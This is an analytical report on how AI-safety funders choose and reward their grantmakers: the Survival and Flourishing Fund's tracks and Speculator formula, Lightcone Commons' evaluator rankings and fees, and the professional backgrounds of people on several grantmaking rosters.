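This account comes from one person, Mowshowitz, who had strong views about EA before he started. Half the panel is anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check his description of how its members thought. His figures for the money are more solid, but a panel can only fund groups that apply. Mowshowitz found the applicants weak that year and wanted more organisations to apply. If most of the good applicants were close to EA, a panel of sceptics would have had to fund them or keep the money. A more varied panel would therefore help only if applications also came from elsewhere, or if the new recommenders found some themselves.

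Mowshowitz's account also shows a weakness in Tallinn's rule about varied perspectives. Someone inside a movement notices its internal disagreements and may believe that six of its members hold very different views, but Mowshowitz thought four of the other five were much alike.

### The Freedom and Fairness tracks

In 2024 the fund doubled the number of recommenders to twelve by adding the two specialised panels, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, to a Main Track of six. The Freedom Track focuses on preventing AI from concentrating authority and on protecting free speech, privacy and self-government. The Fairness Track focuses on using AI to empower the disempowered, including people in poorer countries, and on resisting monopolies and discrimination.

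Applicants can flag their work for either track, but recommenders on every track can fund any eligible application. In effect, the tracks reserve six places for people with particular interests but don't require them to fund work related to those interests.

The Fairness Track did fund different organisations in 2024, with about $2.1m of its $2.26m going to nine recipients that got nothing from the other two tracks. Many were university groups, including Brown University's AI Governance Lab, which got $326,000. As in Ben's case, these grants depended on somebody inviting recommenders who valued the work.

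The overlap was greater in 2025. Only about $0.5m of the Fairness Track's $1.8m went to recipients that neither of the other tracks supported. Its largest recommendation was $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a well-established group, which got $7,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Main Track.

The share of money going to EA-branded organizations appears to have fallen sharply since 2021, by Mowshowitz's test of EA branding. The Centre for Effective Altruism was the only recipient in 2025 with effective altruism in its name, and it got $117,000, or about 0.3% of the money. Adding Lightcone, as he did, raises the share to about 4%. The new tracks can't be the main reason for the fall, because the share is only about 9% on the Main Track alone.

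Some of the fall reflects changes in names rather than in who gets the money. Alpenglow, now the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, applied in 2021 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2025 it got $565,000 with no EA label. We also can't tell from the labels whether the recommenders still think in EA terms, which was Mowshowitz's deeper complaint. The Fairness Track is the best evidence that the fund has tried to find recommenders who don't, but its share of the money fell from 12% in 2024 to 5% in 2025.

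### Equal places, unequal money

The table compares the fund's advance estimates for each track with what the recommenders directed.

| | Main | Freedom | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimate, 2024 | $3m to $10m | $1m to $3m | $1m to $3m |
| Recommended, 2024 | $11.78m | $3.29m | $2.26m |
| Estimate, 2025 | $6m to $12m | $2m to $4m | $2m to $4m |
| Recommended, 2025 | $14.97m | $13.99m | $1.8m |
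| Average per recommender, 2025 | $2.5m | $4.7m | $0.6m |

The Synthetic Mean directed another $3.58m in 2025. The three Freedom recommenders directed nearly as much as the six on the Main Track, and almost eight times as much as the three on the Fairness Track. At least one Freedom recommender must have directed $4.7m or more, and at least one Fairness recommender $0.6m or less, so the gap between individuals was also at least almost eightfold. In 2021, the recommender who directed the most money directed only about twice as much as the one who directed the least.

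The totals don't separate how much Tallinn trusted the recommenders from how much they thought was worth spending. Tallinn could change how much he deferred to each recommender during the round and, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, could also make some final adjustments to the grants.

Some of the Freedom Track's money also depended on other donors. In 2025 the fund introduced *matching pledges*, which pay out only if a recipient raises money elsewhere, and it gave applicants who accepted them a boost in the calculations. Pledges made up about $9.7m of the $34.33m recommended that year. They accounted for most of the money for the Freedom Track's two largest recipients, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PIBBSS, a research group that compares AI with biological and social systems. The pledges reduce the amount the track was certain to give out, but they can't explain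 most of the $12m gap.

Applications flagged for freedom, including those also flagged for fairness, received $11.82m from all the recommenders combined. The Freedom Track's recommenders must therefore have given at least $2.17m of its $13.99m to other work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledged that recommenders had crossed the boundaries between tracks substantially and that this made the distinction less meaningful.

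A recommender's own priorities may therefore matter more than the name of the track. Mowshowitz, a Freedom Track recommender in both years, gave low priority to training programmes and to groups that support other groups, partly because he expected other recommenders to fund them. MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, got $639,000 in 2024 and $289,000 in 2025, all from the Main Track. Other Freedom Track recommenders may have disagreed with him, since in 2025 the track gave $200,000 to AI Safety Camp, another training programme.

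When Tallinn puts people on a panel, he gives them a chance to direct money but doesn't guarantee them any particular amount. The fund will support different kinds of work only if suitable people are invited, Tallinn is willing to defer to them, and they find projects worth the money.

### The search for recommenders in 2026

For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20m to $40m and kept the same three tracks. It again estimated $2m to $4m each for the Freedom and Fairness tracks, even though the Freedom Track had directed more than $12m the year before. It also added three *theme rounds*, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, and estimated $2m to $4m for each.

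The theme rounds have their own recommenders, chosen for relevant expertise, who see only the applications for their theme. Their expertise therefore limits what they can fund much more than it does on the tracks. An animal welfare expert in a theme round can't move the money to general AI research, whereas a Fairness recommender could. Most of the fund's AI safety money will presumably still go through the main round, though the themes partly overlap with AI. The fund was interested in getting AI systems to value animals, for example, and in enhancing human abilities so that people can keep pace with AI.

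The fund asked the public to suggest possible recommenders and networks where it should look for them. It sought people with experience in breaking up concentrations of power, free speech advocacy, diplomacy, embryonic stem cell research and other areas. Few existing grantmakers in the field would have known many candidates in all of these areas.

However, the request appeared on the forum LessWrong, where many readers already belong to the networks the fund knows best. Asking them about other networks may partly make up for this. The fund also has not said how many people it has invited as a result of suggestions, so it is unclear how much they affect its choices.

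The request listed the expertise the fund wanted for the three theme rounds and the two smaller tracks, but none for the Main Track, which has six recommenders and about half of the expected money. The fund may have found suitable people for the Main Track more easily, or it may have found it harder to describe the expertise needed for a track that covers everything.

The fund expected to announce the main results in September 2026 and the theme results by the end of November. It does not appear to have published the names of the 2026 recommenders. Mowshowitz was very probably one of them, since his own count of rounds rose from three in 2025 to four in 2026.

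## How Speculators' budgets rise and fall with later evaluations

A Speculator has usually already given an applicant some of Tallinn's money by the time the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders open the application. Speculators decide alone, sometimes within a week of the request. Their budgets then rise or fall depending on what the next round's recommenders think of their grants. A formula largely determines these changes, whereas at Manifund and the FTX Future Fund somebody had to decide who deserved more money.

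### From about 20 Speculators to about 40

The programme started in 2022 with about 20 volunteers sharing about $4m, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. Around the start of December 2022, *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* reported a total of about $10m, still for about 20 people. On 28 February 2025, the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* reported about $20m for about 40 people.

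The average budget therefore rose from $200,000 to $500,000 in 2022 and was the same in 2025. Tallinn probably caused most of the first rise. As commenters on *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets* noted, he doubled the budgets after FTX collapsed, which would have raised the total from $4m to $8m. The later growth in the total matches the growth in the number of Speculators. So the totals grew more because Tallinn was generous and new people were invited than because good Speculators earned bigger budgets, although individual budgets could differ widely. The fund describes $400,000 as typical, which suggests that a few people have much more.

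The fund publishes no rule for inviting Speculators. In 2022 it said only that it had selected the group together with Tallinn. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist in that group, wrote in his blog post *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn had asked him "along with a bunch of other nerds" to give away $200,000. He called the money unexpected and mentioned no application, interview or work test. In February 2025, 18 of the roughly 40 Speculators had agreed to let the fund name them.

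### Who gets in front of the recommenders

Recommenders can add applications to a round themselves, but more than 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds entered through a Speculator's grant.

A single small grant from a Speculator is enough to get a group into the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 80 recipients in the 2024 round, 71 of which had a Speculator's grant. For 42 of them, that grant was $20,000 or less. The Tarbell Fellowship, which supports journalists who cover AI, got $10,000 from Speculators and then a recommendation of $520,000 in the round.

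Eight of the nine recipients without a Speculator's grant got money from the Fairness Track, and together those eight took more than four-fifths of what it recommended. It was the track's first year, and its recommenders apparently had to recruit most of the groups they funded, including several university labs. The existing Speculators either hadn't noticed these groups or hadn't wanted to back them.

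This had changed by 2025, when every recipient that got more than $5,000 from the Fairness Track also had a Speculator's grant. The fund may have invited different Speculators, or the existing ones may have learned what the new recommenders liked. The fund has since advised Speculators to keep the tracks' aims in mind.

In 2026 Speculators also had to say whether an application belonged in the main round or one of the theme rounds. Each proposal goes to only one round, so a Speculator now influences which recommenders judge it.

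The fund can overrule Speculators, however. Habryka, who helped design the programme, told Chen in 2026 that the fund had blocked Speculators' grants to all advocacy organisations, after about 25 of them had been led to expect money. He guessed that this held up $3m to $10m. Habryka was planning a rival platform and gave the blocked grants as the main reason, so he isn't a neutral source. But the fund has always described a Speculator's budget as a measure of how far it plans to listen to that person's suggestions, which it doesn't have to follow.

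### How the formula works

The fund explains the rule with an invented Speculator called Alice, who has a budget of $200,000.

1. Alice recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute. The fund makes the grant and reduces her budget to $150,000. She never holds the money herself.
2. The $50,000 counts towards whatever the next round recommends for the institute. If the round recommends $80,000, the institute gets another $30,000. If the round recommends $20,000, the institute keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.
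3. The fund uses the recommenders' estimates to value Alice's grant. The most valuable dollar in the round counts as $1 and every other dollar as $1 or less, so a $50,000 grant can't be worth more than $50,000. If Alice is also a recommender, the fund leaves out her own estimates. In the example, her grant is worth $33,000.
4. Tallinn chooses a total sum to put back into all the Speculators' budgets. The fund divides this sum by the total value of their grants to get a multiplier, which in the example is three.
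5. Alice gets back three times $33,000, or $99,000, and her new budget is $249,000.

If the multiplier were one, Alice would get back $33,000 and end up with $183,000. No Speculator could gain at that multiplier, because no grant can be worth more than it cost. Alice would break even at a multiplier of about 1.5.

Budgets therefore depend heavily on the total Tallinn chooses. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only Speculators, and Bob has also spent $50,000 of a $200,000 budget, but on a grant that the recommenders value at only $11,000. If Tallinn puts back the $100,000 they spent, Alice gets $75,000 and Bob gets $25,000, so her budget rises to $225,000 and his falls to $175,000. If Tallinn puts back $200,000 instead, Bob gets $50,000 and loses nothing, even though the recommenders valued his grant at a third of hers. The rule is strict with weak Speculators only when the programme isn't growing,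 and the programme has mostly been growing. The fund doesn't publish its multipliers or anyone's individual budget, so outsiders can't tell how strict the rule has been.

The formula also doesn't reduce the budget of a Speculator who makes no grants. The Future Fund's regrantors lost whatever they hadn't used after six months, but an idle Speculator would keep the full $200,000 unless Tallinn or the fund stepped in. Many Speculators are active. They approved more than $8m of grants in April and May 2026, according to a reply from the fund's side to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical post by one of that year's recommenders.

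Lightspeed Grants adopted the same idea in 2023 for its own fast grants, and let the fund's Speculators spend their existing balances there.

### Whether the next panel is a good judge

The best argument for the rule is that it lets a funder try out people with no record of grantmaking. Tallinn can invite such a person, risk a few hundred thousand dollars, and have others assess their actual grants before giving them more money. EA Funds had to rely on work tests and references to predict how candidates would do, and Manifund's staff have had to judge regrantors who were sometimes their friends.

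The recommenders assess a grant within about a year of when it was made, based on how promising it looks at that point. The Survival and Flourishing Fund generally does not track what organisations do after they get a grant. A Speculator who funds a three-year research project will have a new budget long before anyone knows whether the research worked.

Panels also disagree. In 2023 Speculators gave $70,000 to the Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund then reported a recommendation of only $4,000 from the round. Different panels recommended $213,000 for it in 2024 and $220,000 in 2025. The institute may have improved or needed more money, but anyone who backed it in 2023 probably lost budget for a choice the 2024 panel would have rewarded.

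The estimates that determine whether a Speculator's budget grows were still made in a hurry in 2026, when recommenders had about 200 proposals to skim and had to form opinions on at least 50. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by a Main Track recommender, reports that its writer did not read a single application in full. It describes many of the recommenders as poorly equipped for the job and says some entered numbers that didn't match their views. One had at first entered no value for any money beyond $1.7m, whoever the applicant was. A recommender who suspected he was that person said the figure made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the post. The post still rates the fund's grants as moderately good.

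A more basic problem is that the formula rewards a Speculator for agreeing with the recommenders even when the Speculator has added very little. Suppose one Speculator gives $20,000 to a famous group that the recommenders were certain to see and fund, and another gives $20,000 to an unknown group that the recommenders turn out to like equally well. Both budgets grow by the same amount, but the first Speculator only got the money there sooner, while the second found a group the recommenders would have missed. The fund also values the first dollars to each organisation, which are usually the most useful, so small grants tend to earn the best return per dollar. A Speculator who wanted a bigger budget would do well to make many small grants to popular organisations. Many of the 2024 grants fit this pattern, though most Speculators were probably just trying to get good applicants into the round.

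One commenter on *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* worried about harmful grants. A project might have a 10% chance of looking better to the next panel than all the other Speculators' grants combined, but risk so much harm that it is a bad bet overall. If the formula has no negative values, the Speculator gains if the project goes well and loses at most the cost of the grant if it does harm. If Tallinn put $2m back into budgets and a successful $50,000 grant earned its Speculator $1.5m of that, a 10% chance of success would be worth $150,000 on average, or three times the cost of the grant.

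The incentive disappears in less extreme cases. With a multiplier of three, a $50,000 grant can return at most $150,000, and a 10% chance of that is worth only $15,000. There is no public example of a Speculator making such a bet, and volunteers who care about the cause have little reason to. The fund could still remove the incentive by letting recommenders enter negative values, as Mowshowitz suggested for the main round.

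### Speculators who ignore the panel

The fund responds to the complaint about agreement by telling Speculators that they can decide what to prioritise. They can spend some or all of their budgets on things the recommenders are unlikely to value, as long as they accept a smaller budget afterwards.

Some Speculators evidently give organisations more than the round later recommends. In 2024, seven organisations got a total of $0.85m more from Speculators than the round recommended for them. In 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the excess was $0.59m, again across seven organisations. These figures leave out any group for which the round recommended nothing, so the true amounts may be higher. The largest gap was at a lab at the Australian National University that studies machine intelligence and ethics, which got $480,000 from Speculators against a recommendation of $32,000.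 The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute got $260,000 in 2024 against a recommendation of $53,000. Speculators still gave it another $235,000 the next year, when the recommendation was $85,000.

Aaronson may be the clearest case. He decided to avoid AI risk because others at the fund already covered it, and asked his blog readers to suggest charities instead. Maths and science education came first on his list of interests. Eight of the fund's first 24 grants under the programme went to maths, science and coding education, for a total of $190,000. One went to a boarding school in Maine that a former pupil had recommended to Aaronson in the comments. The fund doesn't say who approved which grant, but Aaronson probably made most of these. If so, he spent nearly all of his $200,000 on causes that a panel concerned mainly with AI was unlikely to reward. He isn't among the 18 Speculators named in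 2025, though he could be one of the anonymous ones.

That seems a good use of the money, and most committees would have made it impossible. But a person can only do it once or twice. Over several rounds, more of the money goes to people whose taste resembles the recommenders', and Tallinn picks the recommenders too. The group may therefore start out varied and become less so, unless he keeps inviting new people or topping up the budgets of those who disagree with his panels.

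The formula can't help choose those new people, because it only compares Speculators with one another and doesn't show what someone outside the group would have funded. If the fund originally invited no one who knew the university labs sought for the Fairness Track, the Speculators could all have done well by the formula without anyone noticing the gap. The fund noticed because it had appointed recommenders with different interests, who found the labs themselves.

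The fund could test more outsiders as Speculators quite cheaply. A grant of $10,000 is enough to put an application in front of the recommenders, so an outsider with $50,000 could put forward five. Giving twenty outsiders that much would cost $1m, about a twentieth of the combined budget in 2025. The fund already asks the public to nominate recommenders, and it could ask for Speculators in the same way.

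## How Lightcone Commons recruits evaluators and lets funders rank them

Oliver Habryka has twice adapted the S-Process for funders other than Tallinn. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, opened Lightspeed Grants in June 2023 with a $5m budget for the round and Tallinn as the main funder.

Lightspeed had about five evaluators. Habryka's team and the funders chose them for their "general reasoning ability" and for networks that included applicants and their referees. An evaluator who already knows a referee can get a frank answer quickly, which mattered in a round with about 600 requests totalling some $150m.

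Each funder told Lightspeed how much money each evaluator should distribute, and could change the amount or withdraw after reading the evaluations. Lightcone Commons works much the same way but aims for a round every three months, with more funders and more evaluators.

### Two ways to become an evaluator

Habryka personally selects some of the evaluators, and funders bring in the others. There is no open application. Habryka's team finds candidates through its earlier grantmaking and through LessWrong and Lighthaven, the forum and conference venue it runs.

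A single funder can add an evaluator Habryka has never heard of. According to Lightcone Commons, anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join as a funder after a call with Habryka, who checks that they will treat applications as sensitive and have a substantial chance of giving at least $50,000 in the round. Other funders can see the added evaluator's rankings by default, so an unknown evaluator could end up directing a much larger funder's money. Organisations and people using pseudonyms can also be evaluators, though Habryka is less likely to pick someone who wants to stay anonymous.

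New evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 hours each round. Unlike the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, they don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, so a specialist can rank projects in one field and ignore the rest. Mowshowitz planned to leave out most work outside his main interests.

That freedom gives Lightcone's staff some influence. They read each application when it arrives and give it several ratings of one to five stars. An evaluator facing hundreds of applications will probably start with the highest-rated ones. One commenter asked Habryka whether the staff's personal criteria would end up determining where the money goes.

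Habryka also decided against special tracks like Freedom and Fairness, which Tallinn's fund uses to reserve places for evaluators with particular interests. He thought such tracks were too opinionated for a neutral platform. Evaluators with those interests therefore join only if Habryka recruits them or a funder brings them.

Funders can still invite applications on a theme. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* is an application page for one such scheme, which Ought sponsors and which covers epistemics, meaning work that helps people reason well. These applications also enter the standard round, so the scheme can bring in more projects without restricting who judges them.

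### Confirmed evaluators and hoped-for ones

When applications opened in the summer of 2026, Habryka named seven people who had agreed to evaluate in the first round:

- Zvi Mowshowitz
- Yafah Edelman, chief strategy officer at the research group Epoch AI
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- Nate Soares, the institute's president
- Caleb Parikh, who also ran the AI Risk Mitigation Fund
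- Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass
- Habryka himself

Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, had agreed to join later rounds.

Habryka listed another ten people he would love to recruit, and stressed that they had neither agreed to take part nor endorsed the process:

- Scott Alexander, the blogger
- Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research
- Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Coefficient Giving
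- Ben Hoskin, who runs a hedge fund and has written reviews of AI charities
- Eric Neyman, who looks for good giving opportunities in policy and advocacy
- Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI
- Kelsey Piper, a journalist at The Argument
- Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project
- Gavin Leech, co-founder of Arb
- Rohin Shah, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind

Ngo and Leech had already been Manifund regrantors. Habryka described four of the 18 people as widely read or known authors, and several others also write a good deal in public. Funders in this scheme have to decide whom to trust, and public writing lets them learn how a person thinks before the round begins. This puts people with equally good judgement who have written little in public, such as someone who has spent the last ten years running a laboratory, at a disadvantage.

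### How the ranking turns into money

Each funder writes a *funding order*, which lists whom to fund first, up to what amount, and whom to fund next. The order can include evaluators, individual projects or both. Funders who back the same evaluator split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

Suppose Mara has $3m to give, Tom has $1m, and two evaluators, Carla and Dev, are taking part. Mara wants Carla to direct $2m and Dev to direct whatever is left. Tom also puts Carla first but thinks $1m is enough for her, and wants Dev to direct the rest of his money.

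1. Both funders want Carla to direct the first $1m. Mara's budget is three times Tom's, so she pays $750,000 and he pays $250,000.
2. Only Mara wants Carla to direct a second $1m, so Mara pays for all of it.
3. Mara has $1.25m left and Tom has $750,000. All of this goes through Dev.

Carla and Dev therefore direct $2m each. Without Tom, Carla would still have directed $2m and Dev would have directed $1m. Tom's $1m only increased Dev's share, even though Tom ranked Carla first.

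The table shows what happens if Tom gives other instructions and Mara's stay the same.

| Tom's instructions | Carla directs | Dev directs |
|---|---|---|
| Tom does not take part | $2m | $1m |
| Carla up to $1m, then Dev | $2m | $2m |
| Everything to Dev | $2m | $2m |
| Carla up to $3m, then Dev | $2.5m | $1.5m |

So the limit a funder sets for an evaluator can matter more than where the funder ranks them. When another funder ranks a popular evaluator highly, that evaluator gets more money to direct only if the new funder sets a higher limit than the others have. Otherwise the extra money goes to evaluators further down the funders' lists, which helps an evaluator whom every funder ranks second.

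Funders face the same temptation as recommenders in the S-Process. If Tom leaves Carla off his list, Mara pays for her and he keeps his whole $1m for other evaluators. The Lightcone Commons website describes the rule as imperfect but good enough. Mara has some protection, because she can change her own order in response, and the round closes only when every funder has approved their final allocation. If the funders keep changing their orders in response to each other, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove one of them, though he thought this very unlikely.

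Evaluators share costs in the same way. If Carla and Dev both want a research lab to get $400,000, they pay $200,000 each and have more to spend on other projects. Lightcone therefore asks evaluators to rank many more projects than their own money would cover.

### What a funder can learn in ten hours

Habryka advises funders to spend most of their time deciding which evaluators they trust and at what point each one's recommendations stop being worth funding. He suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust anyone in the round spend about 10 hours reading evaluations and meeting notes, watching recorded debates between evaluators, and reading the evaluators' other writing to understand how they see the world. A funder who brings a trusted evaluator might need only two or three hours, and one who wants to pick projects directly should allow about 50.

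Much of the platform's appeal for busy donors is the difference between 10 hours and 50. The platform relies on the assumption that judging evaluators takes less knowledge than judging projects, which is only partly true. A donor who can't judge a plan for interpretability research may not be able to judge Carla's assessment of it either. Watching Carla and Dev disagree should help, since each has a reason to point out what the other has missed, but the donor may simply side with whoever argues better.

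Ten hours also allows less than an hour and a half for each of the seven confirmed evaluators. Funders will probably use the time on two or three people they have already heard of, so evaluators with a large public following have a large advantage. Lightcone warns that evaluators who avoid discussion or use pseudonyms are likely to direct less money.

In the first round, funders could not check how an evaluator's earlier rankings on the platform had turned out. They will be able to after a few years, if somebody follows up on the projects. Until then, they are mostly choosing evaluators on the quality of their reasoning and their reputation elsewhere.

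### What the 2% fee rewards

Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders route through them, paid on top of the grants. If evaluators directed all of a $20m round, they would share $400,000. Seven evaluators whom funders trusted equally would get about $57,000 each. Lightcone lowers its fees for very large funders, so the real figure may be smaller. At the full 2%, someone who worked 100 hours and directed $1m would earn $200 an hour, five times what the Long-Term Future Fund offered its managers in 2021.

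Under this fee, evaluators earn more when funders trust them more. In the example above, if Carla persuades Tom to raise his limit for her from $1m to $3m, she directs another $500,000 and earns another $10,000, while Dev loses the same amount. So she has a reason to argue that even the picks far down her list are good. Telling funders frankly that her picks get weak after the first $1m costs her money.

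Funders have some defence against this. They can see which projects Carla would fund with the extra $500,000, Dev has a strong reason to criticise those projects, and anyone who feels misled can drop her three months later. But these defences only work if somebody notices the problem, and a weak grant to a respectable organisation may look fine for years.

The fee does less to encourage hard work on small grants. Carla earns $40,000 for directing $2m whether she splits it among five organisations or 50 individuals, although the individuals will take far longer to assess. Habryka argues that many of the most effective grants are small, but an evaluator who agrees with him will have to look for them largely out of conviction. The FTX Future Fund also paid for volume, but it at least based part of the pay on its own assessment of the grants.

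Lightcone's own fee is another 3%, or $600,000 on a $20m round. Lightcone earns more when evaluators attract more funders, so it has a financial reason to recruit people rich donors already admire. Many of those people may also be excellent judges, and disappointed funders would leave. Even so, Lightcone has an incentive to choose a famous candidate over an obscure one who is slightly better.

### Direct grantors

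A funder can give a *direct grantor* a budget for immediate grants to projects that can't wait for the next round. The role is much like a Speculator's, and the next round can reimburse the budget in a similar way. The main difference is that any funder can invite anyone they like to be a direct grantor.

Grantors can also put themselves on a shared list for other funders to choose from. Habryka recommends this list as one of the easiest ways to start a programme. The list would save funders time, but being on it means only that one funder once trusted that person, perhaps with $10,000. If the next three funders treat the listing as a recommendation, that person could end up with four budgets because of the first funder's quick decision.

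The funder also decides how closely to supervise the grantor. The funder can review each grant, have Lightcone's staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible. A cautious funder could start a grantor they barely know on a small budget and review every grant, then supervise less closely after a few good ones.

These invitations also affect applicants because, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, direct grantors can see applications by default, as funders and evaluators can. Each new grantor can therefore read what hundreds of applicants have written about their plans, and perhaps about their finances.

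Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round. He hopes that, eventually, most successful applicants will get at least some money within a week or two of applying. Direct grantors would then decide how much money many projects could start with, but they would not be gatekeepers as Speculators are, because applications no longer need an early grant to be considered on equal terms in the round.

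### The first round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15m and $25m, with recommendations by about 22 October 2026. His tentative list of funders came to roughly $24m:

- Jaan Tallinn: $10m, provided that others gave $10m
- Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving: about $5m
- two anonymous donors: at least $3m and at least $2m
- the Long-Term Future Fund, which was spending its last money: about $2m
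- the AI Risk Mitigation Fund: about $2m
- Timothy Telleen-Lawton: about $200,000
- Andreas Stuhlmüller: about $100,000

On these figures, Tallinn and Moskovitz would supply about three-fifths of the money, so their opinions of the evaluators would matter far more than anyone else's. If Tallinn already wanted an evaluator to direct millions, Telleen-Lawton and Stuhlmüller could add little to that evaluator's budget. They would make more difference by backing an evaluator the large funders had overlooked, for whom $100,000 might be the whole budget.

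Parikh ran two funds that were together putting in about $4m, and was also one of the evaluators whom funders could follow. Lightcone encourages funds to enter their own staff as evaluators. This is convenient for the funds, but their money may then simply go where their own managers choose, in which case the contest between evaluators matters mainly for the other $20m.

Lightcone Commons had decided the first grants by mid-November. On 1 December, Mowshowitz replaced his usual annual guide to nonprofits with *Giving Tuesday* (2026), a shorter update centred on the platform. The post opens with an appeal for $650,000 for Balsa Research, the policy group he founded. Mowshowitz is open about this, but it shows how easily an evaluator can judge other people's fundraising while raising money himself.

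### Who checks the evaluators

Neither funders nor evaluators can block a grant that another funder wants to make. Habryka wants people who disagree strongly to be able to share the platform, and a veto would make that difficult. But without one, a badly chosen evaluator can do harm as long as one funder keeps trusting them, because the other evaluators can only argue against the grants.

Young wanted more outside scrutiny than that. He thought the field had done too little to investigate its largest donors before FTX collapsed, and asked how people could now fund "semi adversarial" investigations of Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. He said he would welcome applications to the platform from investigative journalists. A journalist who applied would be asking for money from the people under investigation, though with several independent funders, one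 could pay for an investigation of another.

Young had also heard that groups of friends started performing for regrantors in 2022. Mowshowitz similarly worried that the role at Lightcone Commons might distort what people told him, but he was less anxious because this hadn't happened in his rounds for Tallinn. The Lightcone Commons evaluators' names are public, whereas the Future Fund kept its regrantors secret. Austin Chen, replying to Young, respected the Future Fund's reasons but suspected that the secrecy hadn't really worked.

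Young suggested prediction markets on whether each evaluator would fail to declare a conflict of interest that later turned out to be important. The markets would give a public probability for suspicions that people now share only in private. But somebody would have to rule on which conflicts were important, and people who dislike an evaluator could bet the probability up to embarrass them. Chen would like the field to have an "AI safety court" that hears disputes and publishes its reasoning, and such a court could make those rulings.

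## The backgrounds and networks of the people chosen

The same people often appear in several of these schemes. Oliver Habryka has managed a fund, advised Tallinn and built two platforms for distributing other people's money, and several of his evaluators at Lightcone Commons had made grants elsewhere. Enough rosters are public to measure how common this overlap is and to see what jobs the grantmakers hold.

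### Which people the count includes

The count uses seven rosters from four organisations:

- Long-Term Future Fund, 2021: three regular managers and three guests, from EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a report on that spring's grants.
- Long-Term Future Fund, about 2024: eight regular managers and one guest, from the EA Funds staff list. The fund's closing statement in 2026 names only Parikh and Habryka as managers, so the earlier list has to stand in for the team at closure.
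- Manifund, 2023: ten people who joined the programme or made grants in it between July 2023 and January 2024. At least six others had budgets.
- Manifund, 2025: the first ten regrantors. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* puts the final pool at 13.
- Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024: six of the 12 recommenders. The other six are anonymous.
- Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025: nine of the 12 recommenders.
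- Lightcone Commons, 2026: the eight confirmed evaluators, including Katja Grace, who joins after the first round.

Each person is classified by their employer's main work at the time, as far as public descriptions allow. In this section, research groups are nonprofits that study AI, forecasting or security, and organisers run forums, events or training programmes. Some of the Manifund regrantors' jobs come from undated descriptions they wrote for Manifund, so a few may be off by a year or two.

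The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommenders' names but not their jobs, so its two rows in the table rely on posts these people are publicly known to hold: Benjamin Todd at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Deger Turan at the forecasting site Metaculus, Irene Solaiman at the AI company Hugging Face, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár at Carnegie Mellon, and the podcaster Nathan Labenz. The table also relies on public knowledge for Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager in 2021, who ran a small forecasting research institute.

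| Roster | AI company | Research group | Policy body | University | Grantmaker | Investor | Writer or organiser | Independent or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2021 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, about 2024 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Manifund, 2023 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Manifund, 2025 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
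| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Lightcone Commons, 2026 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total places | 6 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 5 |

The 58 places belong to 45 people, some of whom hold more than one. A few classifications are debatable. For example, Constellation counts as a research group, although it also hosts and supports other people's research. Reclassifying them would not change which column is largest.

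### What the grantmakers do for a living

People from research groups hold over a third of the places, and writers and organisers hold another fifth. That fits the argument for part-time grantmakers, since these people work close to the projects they might fund.

Only one place went to someone at a policy organisation, Thomas Larsen, who was then at the Center for AI Policy. This understates how much the people on the rosters know about policy, because several of the research groups also work on it. Still, funders give policy groups a good deal of money. In 2025 Tallinn's recommenders put $1.6m towards the AI Policy Institute alone. Manifund acknowledged in 2026 that many of its past grants had leaned towards technical work, and added five policy and advocacy people to its wish list to correct this.

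Four of the six places held by AI company staff are at Manifund, and Solaiman holds the other two. People inside these companies have knowledge that outsiders lack, but they may fund groups that check their employers' products. Three regrantors gave Apollo Research $335,000 between August and December 2023. Two of them, Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, are Anthropic employees, and Apollo has since tested models for Anthropic before release. The grants followed $2m from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so Apollo did not depend on the regrantors' money.

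Writers and organisers hold eight of the 23 places at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, but only two of the 20 at Manifund. At the first two, public writing helps funders decide whom to trust. Manifund wants people who come across unfunded projects, and a researcher who supervises junior colleagues may come across more of them than an essayist.

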